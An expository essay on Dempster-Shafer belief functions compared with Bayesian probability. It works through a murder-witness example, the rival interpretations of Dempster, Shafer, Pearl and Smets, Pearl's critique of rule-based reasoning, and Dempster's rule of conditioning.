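# Dempster-Shafer belief functions and Bayesian probability: the pignistic transformation and the least-commitment principle

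## Probabilities on single outcomes and masses on sets

Dempster-Shafer theory, also known as evidence theory or the theory of belief functions, is a mathematical framework for reasoning with uncertain and incomplete evidence. It is an alternative to Bayesian probability, in which a rational person's degrees of belief obey the ordinary laws of probability. In both, a person distributes one unit of belief over the possibilities. A Bayesian assigns all of it to single possibilities, while a user of belief functions may also assign some of it to a group of possibilities without deciding how to divide it among them.

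Two further ideas developed around the theory. The pignistic transformation (from the Latin *pignus*, a bet) turns a belief function into ordinary probabilities when somebody has to bet or act. Under the least-commitment principle, a person who finds that several belief functions fit what they know should adopt the one that goes least beyond that knowledge.

Arthur Dempster, a statistician at Harvard, wanted to draw conclusions about the parameters of a statistical model without first assuming probabilities for them, a problem that R. A. Fisher had attacked with arguments few statisticians accepted. Dempster (1967), in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, started from an ordinary probability measure on one space and linked each point of that space to a set of points in a second one. This gives every event in the second space a lower and an upper probability. Glenn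 Shafer, then a doctoral student, was more interested in the method's calculus of belief than in statistical parameters. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, recalls renaming the lower probabilities "degrees of belief" and keeping the word "probability" for objective chances. His 1976 book made the theory known, and in 1981 the artificial intelligence researcher Jeff Barnett named it Dempster-Shafer theory. In 1988 Philippe Smets, a Belgian physician turned statistician, introduced his own version, the transferable belief model, which represents beliefs without assuming underlying probabilities. Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, dislikes Barnett's label because it covers several models that share the same mathematics but interpret it differently. The field is still active, and *BELIEF 2026*, a page of the Belief Functions and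 Applications Society (BFAS), lists the ninth international conference for October 2026 in Nanjing.

### The Bayesian picture

A Bayesian gives every proposition A a number P(A) between 0 and 1, with 1 for certainty. The central axiom is additivity. If A and B cannot both be true, then

P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B).

It follows that P(A) and P(not A) always sum to 1. On learning that B is true, and nothing more, the person moves to the conditional probabilities

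P(A | B) = P(A ∩ B) / P(B).

Bayes' rule is this same formula with P(B | A) × P(A) written in the numerator. To choose an act, the person gives each outcome a utility, a number for how desirable it is, and takes the act with the highest expected utility:

EU(act) = Σ P(s) × U(act, s), summed over the possible states s of the world.

This simple form assumes that the act does not influence which state obtains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, the great strength of the Bayesian approach is that it covers belief, updating and action, and no rival has an equally developed account of all three.

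Bayesian probability seems weakest at representing ignorance. In the encyclopedia's example, Sophia knows nothing about wine and wonders whether an Austrian Schilcher is red or white. Under the principle of indifference, she spreads her probability evenly over the options and gives each colour 0.5. She also gives 0.5 to heads on a coin she knows is fair, so the same number represents both ignorance and exact knowledge of the chances. Her probabilities also depend on how she lists the options. If she spreads her probability evenly over many possible colours of a marble, she is nearly certain that the marble is not blue, but if she lists only "blue" and "not blue", she gives each 0.5.

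Bayesians have an answer to the first complaint. Brian Skyrms and Hannes Leitgeb hold that the difference between the wine and the coin lies in how Sophia's probabilities respond to new evidence. A little information about wine would change her probability a lot, while a few more tosses of a fair coin would hardly change it. Her probabilities for future evidence do contain this difference, but the number 0.5 alone doesn't show it, and she still considers a bet on the next toss exactly as good as a bet on the wine.

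### One witness and three suspects

A belief function is defined on a frame, written Ω, which is a finite set of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. Each subset of the frame stands for a proposition. If the frame is a set of murder suspects, the subset {Phil, Tom} stands for the proposition that the killer is Phil or Tom.

A mass function m gives each subset of the frame a weight of zero or more, and the weights sum to 1. The mass m(A) is the part of a person's belief that supports A but nothing more specific. Subsets with positive mass are called focal sets. Smith (2022), in *Respecting evidence*, compares assigning masses to hanging a pan from every non-empty subset, cutting a metal rod of unit mass into pieces of any length, and laying the pieces in the pans. A Bayesian may put pieces only in the pans that hang from single possibilities.

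Smets illustrates the idea with a murder case, and a slightly enlarged version of it will serve for comparing the two theories in numbers. A witness says that the killer was a man. The investigator judges the witness 0.7 reliable. The suspects are Phil, Tom and Mary (Mary is the addition), so Ω = {Phil, Tom, Mary}. If the witness is reliable, the killer is Phil or Tom, and the testimony does nothing to separate them. If the witness is not reliable, the testimony is worthless: the witness may have lied, or may have seen some man who had nothing to do with the killing. A worthless testimony can still be true by accident, so the remaining 0.3 does not count against the men, and none of it goes to Mary in particular. It stays on the whole frame:

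m({Phil, Tom}) = 0.7 and m(Ω) = 0.3.

The 0.7 is an ordinary probability, but it is the probability that the witness is reliable. In Dempster's mapping, the first space has two points, "reliable" and "unreliable", with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The mapping sends "reliable" to {Phil, Tom} and "unreliable" to Ω, and each set has as its mass the probability of the point mapped to it. *Introduction to the theory of belief functions* (Pichon, 2025) gives a military example with the same structure. An ally reports, over a link that has a 0.1 probability of being out of order, that the enemy will attack one of two named targets out of five. The set of those two targets gets mass 0.9, and the set of all five gets 0.1.

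Three functions summarise a mass function, each by a different way of adding up the masses:

Bel(A) = Σ m(B), over all non-empty B that lie inside A (B ⊆ A)

Pl(A) = Σ m(B), over all B that overlap A (A ∩ B ≠ ∅)

Q(A) = Σ m(B), over all B that contain A (A ⊆ B)

Bel(A), the belief in A, is the support that A already has. Any mass on {Phil} would count towards belief in {Phil, Tom}, the set of male suspects, because if the killer is Phil then the killer is a man. Pl(A), the plausibility of A, also includes mass that does not yet support A but could if further information narrowed the sets down. Q(A), the commonality of A, is harder to interpret as an attitude and is mainly a tool of calculation, useful for combining bodies of evidence.

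The last column below holds a Bayesian's probabilities, to which the text comes in a moment.

| Subset | m | Bel | Pl | Q | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {Phil} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| {Tom} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| {Mary} | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| {Phil, Tom} | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| {Phil, Mary} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| {Tom, Mary} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
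| Ω | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |

Phil has belief 0 and plausibility 1 because no evidence points specifically to him or rules him out. Mary also has belief 0, but her plausibility is only 0.3 because the testimony, if reliable, clears her.

### Why belief in A and belief in not-A can fall short of 1

The investigator's belief that a man did it is 0.7, and the belief that a woman did it is 0. The sum is 0.7. The missing 0.3 lies on Ω, which contains both men and Mary, so it fits inside neither {Phil, Tom} nor {Mary} and counts for neither. This holds in general. Mass on a set that straddles A and its complement goes into neither belief, and the shortfall is exactly the total mass on such sets. When the empty set has no mass,

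1 − Bel(A) − Bel(not A) = Pl(A) − Bel(A), and Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A).

(Smets lets mass fall on the empty set when pieces of evidence contradict each other. Nothing in the murder case does so yet.)

Dempster (2010), in *Statistical Inference from a Dempster-Shafer Perspective*, expresses the same thing as a triple (p, q, r), where p is the probability for an assertion, q is the probability against it, and r is the probability of "don't know", which is always zero in Bayesian probability. The triple is (0.7, 0, 0.3) for "a man did it", (0, 0.7, 0.3) for "Mary did it", and (0, 0, 1) for "Phil did it".

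Smith thinks the failure of additivity is a consequence of a more basic disagreement between the two theories, and he seems right. Both theories add up masses from smaller sets to larger ones. They disagree about whether evidence can ever support a set of outcomes without supporting its members in some definite proportion. If it can, some mass is assigned to the set as a whole, and additivity therefore fails.

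Nor does dropping additivity mean that anything goes. For any A and B a belief function satisfies

Bel(A ∪ B) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B) − Bel(A ∩ B),

along with a matching inequality for every larger number of sets. Those inequalities look opaque, but on a finite frame they amount to the requirement that non-negative masses generate Bel. The masses are also recoverable from the beliefs. For any non-empty A,

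m(A) = Σ (−1)^(|A| − |B|) × Bel(B), over all B ⊆ A,

where |A| is the number of members of A. Applied to the whole frame of suspects, the formula takes the belief in Ω, subtracts the beliefs in the three pairs and adds back the beliefs in the three individuals: 1 − 0.7 + 0 = 0.3, as it should be. So m, Bel, Pl and Q carry the same information, and an author can work with whichever is handiest.

### The Bayesian's answer to the same testimony

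A Bayesian needs something that the belief function did without: a prior, meaning probabilities for the three suspects before the witness spoke. Take a uniform prior of 1/3 each. If the witness is reliable, Phil and Tom have probability 1/2 each. If not, the prior stands. Weighting the two cases by 0.7 and 0.3 gives

P(Phil) = P(Tom) = 0.7 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.45

P(Mary) = 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.10.

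Smets does the Bayesian calculation for his own version this way. It requires 0.7 to be the probability that the witness is reliable *given* the testimony. A stricter Bayesian would take 0.7 as the probability before the witness spoke, and would then ask how often an unreliable witness says "a man", whatever the truth. If it is two times in three, the uniform-prior figures above stay at 0.45 each for Phil and Tom and 0.10 for Mary. If it is half the time, Phil and Tom get about 0.46 each and Mary about 0.08.

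The Bayesian gives "a man did it" a probability of 0.90, while the investigator's belief in it is 0.7. The extra 0.2 comes from the prior, which adds two thirds of the remaining 0.3. Smets calls such a contribution the random component of the probability, and holds that it would be relevant only if a random process had picked the killer from a population with the right share of men. He adds that a court may not convict on the ground that most such crimes are committed by members of some group. This second argument is weaker, because rules about what a court may use are partly about fairness, and someone who accepts them can still think that the excluded facts bear on who did it.

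The prior raises the same difficulty as in the marble example. If the Bayesian spreads the prior evenly over the killer's sex instead of over the three names, Mary starts at 1/2 and each man at 1/4. After the testimony, the probabilities are 0.15 for Mary and 0.425 for each man. The masses are 0.7 and 0.3 either way. A Bayesian can reply that real investigators seldom know so little, and that what they know should determine the prior.

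All these Bayesian figures lie between the event's belief and its plausibility. Cuzzolin (2026), in *Statistical inference with belief functions*, states the general result. Every belief function determines a credal set, which contains all the probability functions that give each event at least its belief. These are exactly the functions obtained by dividing each mass, in any proportions, among the members of its focal set. In the murder case, the credal set contains exactly those probability functions that give Mary 0.3 or less. The uniform-prior answer divides each of the two masses equally within its focal set, as the pignistic transformation will also do. Whether Bel should be interpreted as describing such a set is disputed. Smets (2013), in *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model*, rejects that interpretation and denies that an unknown true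 probability lies between the belief and the plausibility.

### Three special shapes

Some mass functions have a form that makes them behave in a particularly simple way.

If all the mass is on single possibilities, the belief function is an ordinary probability function. For example, if the three suspects had drawn lots to decide who would do the killing, each would get mass 1/3, no set of two or more suspects would get any mass, and Bel(A) would equal Pl(A) for every set A. Such belief functions are called Bayesian. Dempster-Shafer theory therefore includes probability as a special case, at least for representing beliefs.

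The vacuous belief function assigns all the mass to the frame Ω. Every proposition except Ω then has belief 0, and every non-empty proposition has plausibility 1. This function represents total ignorance, so it lets Sophia distinguish the two cases to which she had given the same probabilities. She assigns m({heads, tails}) = 1 for a coin she knows nothing about, and m({heads}) = m({tails}) = 0.5 for a coin she knows is fair.

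Smets argues that someone who is ignorant about which outcome is true should give each outcome zero belief. Suppose three sheets of paper, labelled A, B and C, each carry a proposition. Exactly one proposition is true, and you haven't been told what any of them is. By symmetry, your beliefs in A, B and C have the same value, α. Smets then says that you have exactly as much reason to believe "A or B" as to believe C, so your belief in "A or B" is also α. No probability function can satisfy these conditions, because additivity makes the belief in "A or B" equal to 2α. That forces α to be 0, but the probabilities of three exhaustive options must sum to 1. A belief function only needs Bel(A ∪ B) ≥ 2α. Since Bel(A ∪ B) = α, α must again be 0, which a belief function allows. The derivation is sound, but it depends on the step from C to "A or B". A Bayesian will say that "A or B" covers two of the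 three sheets and so deserves more belief than C. Smets's premise is plausible only if belief measures support from evidence, which is the point in dispute.

Using zero to mean "no evidence" has an odd consequence. Before a toss of the unknown coin, belief in tails is 0. After the coin visibly lands heads, belief in tails is still 0. A referee put this to Smith as a case of belief failing to respond to decisive evidence. Smith replies that the evidence was for heads, where belief has gone from 0 to 1, and that the observer still has no evidence for tails. The plausibility of tails has also dropped from 1 to 0. The reply works, but it shows that Bel(A) doesn't fully describe the evidence about A without Pl(A).

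The remaining shape is the consonant one, in which the focal sets are nested, each inside the next. The murder case is an example, because {Phil, Tom} lies inside Ω. For a consonant belief function, maxima and minima replace sums:

Pl(A ∪ B) = max(Pl(A), Pl(B)) and Bel(A ∩ B) = min(Bel(A), Bel(B)).

For a consonant belief function, the plausibility of any set is that of its most plausible member. The contour function, which gives the plausibility of each single possibility, therefore determines the whole belief function. In this consonant case, the contour function is also called a possibility distribution. Here it is 1 for Phil and Tom and 0.3 for Mary.

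Pichon gives a method for recovering the masses from the contour function. The function's distinct values are listed from highest to lowest, with a 0 at the end. For each value before the final 0, all the possibilities that reach it form a set, and the mass of that set is the difference between the value and the next one on the list. For the suspects, the list is 1, 0.3, 0. Phil and Tom reach 1, so {Phil, Tom} gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. All three suspects reach 0.3, so Ω gets 0.3 − 0 = 0.3. These masses match the original mass function.

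The recipe fails when the focal sets are not nested. Daniel Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow in an unknown proportion. For the next ball drawn, m({red}) = 1/3 and m({black, yellow}) = 2/3, and these two sets do not overlap. The contour function is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for both black and yellow. From these values, the recipe produces masses of 1/3 on {black, yellow}, 1/3 on the whole frame and 1/3 on the empty set, which do not match the urn's mass function. With six possibilities, a general belief function can need a mass for each of 63 non-empty subsets, while a consonant one needs only the six values of its contour function.

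## What a degree of belief means in each theory

Many Bayesians explain degrees of belief in terms of bets. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of modern Bayesianism, took P(A) to be the single price at which a person would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if A is true and nothing if it is false. A Bayesian who gives "a man did it" a probability of 0.9 would therefore buy or sell the ticket for 0.90. Users of belief functions have no agreed interpretation of their numbers. They all get 0.7 for "a man did it" from the witness's testimony, but they disagree about what the 0.7 measures, and therefore about what anyone may conclude from it.

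### A bound on an unknown probability

In Dempster's model there really is a probability that a man did it, and the evidence settles only part of it. Smets sets out how the bounds arise. In the murder case,

P(a man did it) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × x,

where x is the probability that a man did it if the witness is unreliable. Nobody knows x. Setting it to 0 gives 0.7, the belief, and setting it to 1 gives 1, the plausibility. The Bayesian with a uniform prior set it to 2/3 and got 0.9. On this interpretation the investigator may say something quite plain: the probability that a man did it is at least 0.7. But that presupposes that the suspects have probabilities in the first place, which one might well doubt about a single murder.

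The credal-set interpretation starts from a set of probability functions rather than the mapping. A person might hold such a set because they know some frequencies only within limits or because, as the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed, they are undecided among several probability functions. The statistician Peter Walley interprets the lower bounds as buying prices, without de Finetti's requirement that buying and selling prices be equal. The investigator would pay up to 0.70 for a ticket on "a man did it" but would sell one only for 1.

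Each belief function determines a credal set, but many credal sets have lower bounds that no belief function reproduces. Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, gives an example that can be adapted to the three suspects. Suppose the investigator knows only that no suspect has a probability above 1/2. The lowest possible probability is then 0 for each suspect and 1/2 for each pair, because the third suspect can have a probability of at most 1/2. A matching belief function would need no mass on single suspects and a mass of 1/2 on each of the three pairs. These masses add up to 1.5, but the total must be 1. Someone who only wants bounds on probabilities therefore has a reason to work with credal sets directly.

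### A message whose meaning depends on chance

Shafer introduced the name "belief function" partly to stop people from reading the numbers as bounds. He argues in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992) that probability has its full meaning only in games of chance, where long-run frequencies are known and reasonable degrees of belief match them. Elsewhere, he says, people construct probabilities by comparing their evidence with such a game. In a murder case with a witness, for example, a Bayesian compares the murder to a lottery that picked the killer from the suspects, while a user of belief functions uses no such lottery and compares the witness to one drawn at random from a pool in which 70% are reliable.

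Shafer calls the games used for comparison canonical examples. In the simplest, a witness named Betty tells him that a tree fell on his car. Witnesses like her have been reliable 90% of the time, so his belief that a tree fell on the car is 0.9. The 90% is the frequency with which these witnesses were reliable on all sorts of subjects. None had ever mentioned a tree on his car, so there is no frequency of fallen trees for the 0.9 to bound. Shafer writes, "There is no P(A)," where P(A) is the supposed true probability of A.

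His more general example is a randomly coded message. A sender chooses a true statement, and somebody else encodes it with a code drawn at random. The receiver knows the possible codes and their probabilities, but not which one was drawn. The receiver decodes the message with each code in turn and gives each result the probability of its code. Pichon (2025), in *Introduction to belief functions*, applies this to a spy's report on a possible enemy attack. The receiver gets the word BANANA, which means that the spy couldn't tell under a code with probability 1/3, and "no attack" under a code with probability 2/3. So "no attack" gets mass 2/3, and the whole frame gets 1/3.

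A Bayesian will object that the word BANANA is itself evidence about which code was drawn. Suppose the spy reports "no attack" 45% of the time and "couldn't tell" 10% of the time. Then the probability of the second code, given the word received, is

(2/3 × 0.45) / (2/3 × 0.45 + 1/3 × 0.10) = 0.9.

If the spy reports "no attack" 10% of the time and "couldn't tell" 80% of the time, the same formula gives 0.2, but the belief function does not change. Laskey (2013) argues in *Belief in Belief Functions* that the general difference is that users of belief functions do not condition on the parts of the evidence for which they have no probabilities. Shafer would answer that these percentages do not exist, because the receiver knows nothing about how the spy chooses what to report. That is a fair answer if the receiver knows nothing, but a receiver with even a rough idea of the spy's habits ignores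 useful information by staying at 2/3.

### The probability of a proof

Pearl proposes that Bel(A) is the probability that the evidence proves A. If we draw a set of axioms at random, with probability 0.7 it includes "the witness is reliable", which together with the testimony proves that a man did it. With probability 0.3 it doesn't, and nothing follows about the killer. In neither case can we prove that Phil did it or that he didn't, so both propositions have belief 0.

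Bel is therefore a probability, but it is the probability that the evidence proves someone is the killer, rather than that they are the killer. Occasionally the probability of a proof is what somebody wants to know. Pearl (1999), in an email to other researchers titled *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions*, describes a school drawing up its timetable. One teacher has an 80% chance of being unable to work on Mondays and Thursdays. A colleague who hates Tuesday evenings asks how likely the school is to be *forced* to assign them one because no other feasible timetable is left. Bel gives this probability, and Pl gives the probability that a Tuesday evening will be possible. Courts may also need a probability of this kind. The Swedish jurist Per Olof Ekelöf held that the probability that the fact to be proved really produced the evidence matters more legally than the probability of the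 fact itself.

But an engineer deciding which part of a circuit to replace wants to know how likely each part is to be faulty, and the probability that a fault can be proved could be a bad guide to that. Pearl concludes that the name "belief function" is misleading.

Shafer is also uncomfortable with talk of provability because, if he listened to witnesses like Betty all his life, they would not prove 90% of the time that a tree fell on his car. Pearl answers in *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"* that the proof starts from what Betty said on this occasion, and that its probability follows from her reliability. This seems right, and it leaves Shafer and Pearl closer than their language suggests. They mainly disagree about whether the probability of a proof matters when one could ask for the probability of truth. Shafer's position is that people often lack the evidence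 to construct a probability of truth.

### Support with no probability beneath it

Smets does not use probability in the foundations of his theory. In the transferable belief model, Bel(A) is the degree of "justified specific support" for A. The support is justified because it counts only mass on sets that imply A, and specific because it leaves out mass on the empty set, which would support A and its negation equally. The 0.7 is how strongly the investigator's evidence supports "a man did it".

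Bayesians argue that a person whose bets do not follow the probability laws will act irrationally. Smets accepts this argument for bets, and constructs probabilities when a decision is due, but denies that it applies to beliefs that nobody is acting on.

It is hard to say what makes 0.7 a better degree of belief than 0.6. Shafer argues that a theory of evidence needs canonical examples against which people can calibrate their judgements, and complains that Smets uses them only half-heartedly. Smets sets the belief in an event equal to its chance when the chance is known, but does not derive the theory's rules from such cases. Pearl thinks that by removing every connection to probability, Smets has removed the only link to experience. I find this objection hard to answer in the murder case, where Smets too gets the 0.7 from the witness's reliability.

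### Ignorance and the unexamined die

The main advantage claimed for belief functions is how they represent ignorance. Suppose a laboratory has tested one die and found it fair, and nobody has examined a second die. "Six" has belief 1/6 for the tested die and 0 for the unexamined one, while the principle of indifference gives it a probability of 1/6 for both.

Smets's argument from the three unread sheets of paper is meant to show that this 0 is required. Its disputed step, that "A or B" deserves no more belief than C, has some merit. For all you know, the author of the sheets wrote "Phil did it" on A, "Tom did it" on B and "a woman did it" on C, so you can't infer from the number of sheets how many possibilities each proposition covers. A Bayesian can answer that you also don't know which proposition is on which sheet. Whatever the three propositions say, you have no more reason to expect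 the true one on one sheet than on another, so you are in the same position as someone who saw the sheets being shuffled. That person should give "A or B" a probability of 2/3.

Bayesians can also represent the difference between the dice, by putting probabilities on the chances themselves. Smets describes this as what strict Bayesians would recommend. For the tested die, all the probability goes on the hypothesis that each face has a chance of 1/6. For the unexamined die, the Bayesian might spread it uniformly over all possible combinations of chances. Both models give 1/6 for a six on the next throw. After k sixes in n throws, however, the second model gives

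P(six on the next throw) = (k + 1) / (n + 6).

Ten sixes in a row raise this probability to 11/16, or about 0.69, while the probability for the tested die stays at 1/6. These figures quantify Skyrms and Leitgeb's reply that ignorance shows in how probabilities respond to evidence. The starting probability still depends on how one lists the options. A Bayesian who lists only "six" and "not six", and spreads probability uniformly over the chance of a six, starts at 1/2.

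Other Bayesians use a set of priors instead of a single one. If the set contains every probability function on the six faces, the probability of a six ranges from 0 to 1, just as it does for the vacuous belief function. But if the set includes every prior over the chances, the probability of a six on the next throw still ranges from 0 to 1 even after ten sixes in a row, because some of the priors barely change in response to the evidence. To learn anything, the person must leave some priors out, and then they are no longer totally ignorant.

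The argument from ignorance is a decent case against describing a person's whole state of opinion with one uniform distribution over outcomes, but it doesn't favor belief functions over sets of priors.

### Smets's axioms and the one a Bayesian rejects

Smets (2003) names two ways to justify a model of belief: persuasive definitions backed by examples, or axioms. Smets, in *Quantifying Beliefs by Belief Functions*, takes the axiomatic route. The argument runs roughly as follows:

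- A rational person's belief in each proposition is a single number between 0 and 1. Any two propositions are therefore comparable, which already excludes credal sets.
- Propositions that are equivalent, given the person's evidence, get the same number.
- Further conditions govern what happens when the person divides the possibilities more finely, merges them, or learns something compatible with what they already accept.
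- A closure axiom says that any measure of belief can be derived from measures on less detailed frames.

Smets derives belief functions from these axioms, provided that refinement and conditioning take the lowest values they allow. The highest values give plausibility functions instead.

Smets points out that ordinary probability satisfies nearly all of this, except that it does not satisfy both preservation and homomorphism. As the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors defined these terms, preservation means that what was certain stays certain when compatible information arrives. Homomorphism means that updating a weighted mixture of two states of belief gives the same result as updating each state separately and then mixing them with the old weights. Bayesian conditioning violates homomorphism, which is the condition a Bayesian would reject.

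Smets has an example that shows what is at stake. One circuit in a machine has failed. It came from factory A, whose circuits are all green, or from factory B, whose circuits are white or pink. Say that the mechanic's belief is 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. A sensor then reports that the broken circuit is not pink. Smets moves the 0.6 from "white or pink" to "white" and leaves the 0.4 alone, on the ground that colour has nothing to do with failure. A Bayesian who thinks that half of B's circuits are pink gets

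P(A | not pink) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3) ≈ 0.57.

A circuit from B might well have been pink, and this one wasn't, which counts somewhat against B. Smets replies that the Bayesian answer is right only if the broken circuit was drawn at random, and that it was not. Still, the Bayesian seems right about the direction. If any of B's circuits are pink, the report makes A more probable, though the mechanic may not know how much more. Smets (1997) recommends such requirements for assessing rival models of belief, and they are useful for that. But someone who accepts the Bayesian answer about the circuit has no reason to accept the conclusion of the axiomatic argument.

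### Pearl's charge about if-then rules

Pearl's 1990 paper criticizes how belief functions represent incomplete knowledge, how they update it and how they pool evidence. The criticism of representation concerns rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly" or "smoke suggests fire". Pearl regards these rules as the building blocks of human knowledge, and an expert may be sure of them while having no idea of the prior probabilities.

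A Bayesian writes "if A then B" as a conditional probability, say P(B | A) = 0.9. Belief functions put weight on plain propositions, so designers of expert systems usually put mass 0.9 on "not-A or B", which is true whenever A is false or B is true. Once A is certain, this gives B a belief of 0.9, as it should. The trouble comes when A is uncertain. Take two rules:

- If A then B, with strength 0.9.
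- If not-A then B, with strength 0.7.

Either A or not-A is true, so B seems to deserve at least 0.7. Dempster's rule, which multiplies the masses and intersects the sets, gives this instead:

| Rules in force | What they jointly establish | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| Both | B | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 |
| Only the first | not-A or B | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
| Only the second | A or B | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 |
| Neither | nothing | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 |

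Only the top row implies B, so Bel(B) = 0.63. If the person had any probability for A, the answer would lie between 0.7 and 0.9. With P(A) = 0.5, the same method gives 0.8. The answer falls outside this range only when the person has no view about A, which is the situation belief functions are supposed to handle well. More detail makes the problem worse. In a hypothetical database of Pearl's, splitting one of two groups into four subgroups, each with its own rule, lowers the belief from 0.63 to about 0.06, because a proof by cases now needs five rules to hold at once.

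Reasoning by cases is one of three patterns that go wrong. The second is chaining rules that shouldn't be chained. "If the sprinkler was on, the ground is wet" and "if the ground is wet, it rained" are both sensible, but with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8, learning that the sprinkler was on produces a belief of 0.72 that it rained. The third is contraposition. "Not-A or B" is equivalent to its contrapositive, so every rule also supports inferring not-A from not-B. Pearl's example has the rules "intelligent people are popular" and "fat people are unpopular". With a strength of 0.8 each, learning that Joe is fat produces a belief of 0.64 that he is not intelligent.

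Pearl shows that a better coding of the two rules about B would not solve the problem, because no belief function matches the lowest probabilities the rules allow. If the rules are exact conditional probabilities and P(A) can take any value, the lowest possible probabilities are 0.7 for B, 0.1 for not-B, 0.3 for "A and B are both true or both false", and 0.1 for "exactly one of them is true". Each combination of truth values for A and B has a lowest probability of 0, so a belief function with these values would need masses of 0.7, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 on those four propositions. These add up to 1.2, but the masses of a belief function must add up to 1.

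### The replies of Shafer and Smets

Shafer replies mostly by limiting the scope of belief functions, which he says are for everyday reasoning with unexpected evidence, where nobody has compiled frequencies. He also rejects the distinction behind Pearl's charge, between knowledge about how things generally go and evidence about what actually happened. Most of what he knows, he says, such as that his shirt is white, has nothing to do with general tendencies. Pearl answers with counterfactuals. If all the blocks on a table are green, nobody infers that a blue block would have been green had it been on the table. But if a shop paints all its boxes green, people do infer that a blue box would have been green had the shop painted it. Pearl has the stronger argument here, since people evidently do treat some generalisations as rules. But his argument does not refute Shafer's narrower claim that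 a theory can be good for weighing testimony without being good for storing rules.

Smets replied in *Resolving misunderstandings about belief functions* (1992). According to Pearl, Smets holds that the bad conclusions come from leaving out information. If obesity and intelligence are unrelated, the analyst should add that constraint. If penguins are exceptions, the rule should say that *typical* birds fly and that penguins are not typical. Pearl doubts that the language of belief functions can express the first constraint. If Tim is a bird that looks like a penguin, and things that look like penguins usually are penguins, the second repair makes the high mass on "Tim is a typical bird" count against his being a penguin.

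Smets defends the low number in reasoning by cases. Suppose there are three potential killers, each of whom independently picks a gun with probability 0.2 and a knife with probability 0.8. One of them will do the killing, and you don't know how that one is selected. Belief that the killer will use a gun is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, since a gun is guaranteed only if all three have picked one. Smets considers this reasonable because whoever selects the killer may like knives and may know who has picked what. The 0.63 has the same justification, since it is what remains if something settles A in the way least favourable to B. Pearl then asks what happens if you know that the killer is selected *before* anyone picks a weapon. The selection could not then favour the knife, and 0.2 is plainly right, but Pearl sees no way to represent this knowledge in the belief function. This is a strong objection,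 because the low number is reasonable only if the choice of killer could depend on the weapons picked, and people often know that it couldn't.

Didier Dubois and Henri Prade suggested a more promising repair, which was to treat each rule as a constraint on a family of belief functions. Pearl found that rules behave better this way, but worried about how much computation would be needed without Dempster's rule.

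### Generalised probability or evidence

Halpern and Fagin (1990), in *Two Views of Belief*, trace problems like these to a confusion between two uses of the same mathematics. In one use, a belief function is a generalised probability. A person knows the probabilities of some events, and Bel(A) is the lowest probability A could have given what they know. Ellsberg's urn fits this use well, because the known proportions make Bel(red) 1/3 and Bel(yellow) 0.

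In the other use, a belief function represents a piece of evidence, which turns the probabilities a person had before into the ones they should have afterwards. The witness's testimony multiplies each suspect's prior probability by that suspect's plausibility, 1 for Phil and Tom and 0.3 for Mary, and the investigator then rescales the results to sum to 1. A uniform prior becomes about 0.43 for each man and 0.13 for Mary. A prior of 1/2 for Mary and 1/4 for each man becomes about 0.23 for Mary and 0.38 for each man. (A strict Bayesian gets the same figures by assuming that an unreliable witness would always say "a man".)

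According to Halpern and Fagin, updating makes sense for a generalised probability, while combining two belief functions by Dempster's rule makes sense only if they represent evidence. This fits Pearl's two rules, which state part of a probability model. Treating them as constraints on probabilities gives a lower bound of 0.7 for B, while combining them as though they were the testimony of two independent witnesses gives 0.63. Pearl also concludes that belief functions are most useful for representing evidence that will be used in a Bayesian calculation, though he sees fewer applications for them than Halpern and Fagin do.

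Smets does not accept the choice. In the transferable belief model, one belief function expresses a person's whole opinion, as a generalised probability would, and Dempster's rule can still combine it with others. He also insists that nobody can judge the rival interpretations from a single state of belief, because most of their differences appear only when new information arrives.

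## Learning that something is true

Suppose the investigator learns that Phil was in hospital on the night of the murder. Before this, the masses were 0.7 on {Phil, Tom}, because a witness said the killer was a man, and 0.3 on all three suspects. Dempster's rule, Bayes' rule and a third method based on credal sets all rule out Phil, but they give quite different results for Tom.

### Moving the masses

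Under Dempster's rule of conditioning, someone who learns that A is true removes from each focal set the members that lie outside A. The mass of each set moves to what remains of it. If two sets leave the same remainder, their masses are added, and if nothing remains of a set, its mass goes to the empty set.

Here A is {Tom, Mary}. The 0.7 on {Phil, Tom} moves to {Tom}, and the 0.3 on Ω moves to {Tom, Mary}:

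m({Tom}) = 0.7 and m({Tom, Mary}) = 0.3.

Belief that Tom is guilty rises from 0 to 0.7, and the plausibility that he is guilty stays at 1. For Mary, belief stays at 0 and plausibility at 0.3. The transferable belief model is named after this transfer of mass.

If the investigator had cleared both men, {Phil, Tom} would have lost all its members. The 0.7 would then fall on the empty set, leaving 0.3 on {Mary}. Shafer discards mass on the empty set and rescales the rest to sum to 1, which makes Mary certainly guilty. Smets leaves the 0.7 where it fell, as a measure of how badly the testimony conflicts with the discovery. With Shafer's rescaling, the rule has a compact form:

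Pl(B | A) = Pl(A ∩ B) / Pl(A), and Bel(B | A) = 1 − Pl(not B | A).

This is the ordinary formula for conditional probability with plausibilities in place of probabilities, and it reduces to that formula when all the mass is on single possibilities.

Smets argues for Dempster's rule of conditioning from the premise that new evidence should only move mass from a set to its subsets. Of all such transfers that leave no plausibility outside A, Dempster's rule commits the person least. The argument works if learning A should never change how much weight each piece of earlier evidence carries, which a Bayesian denies.

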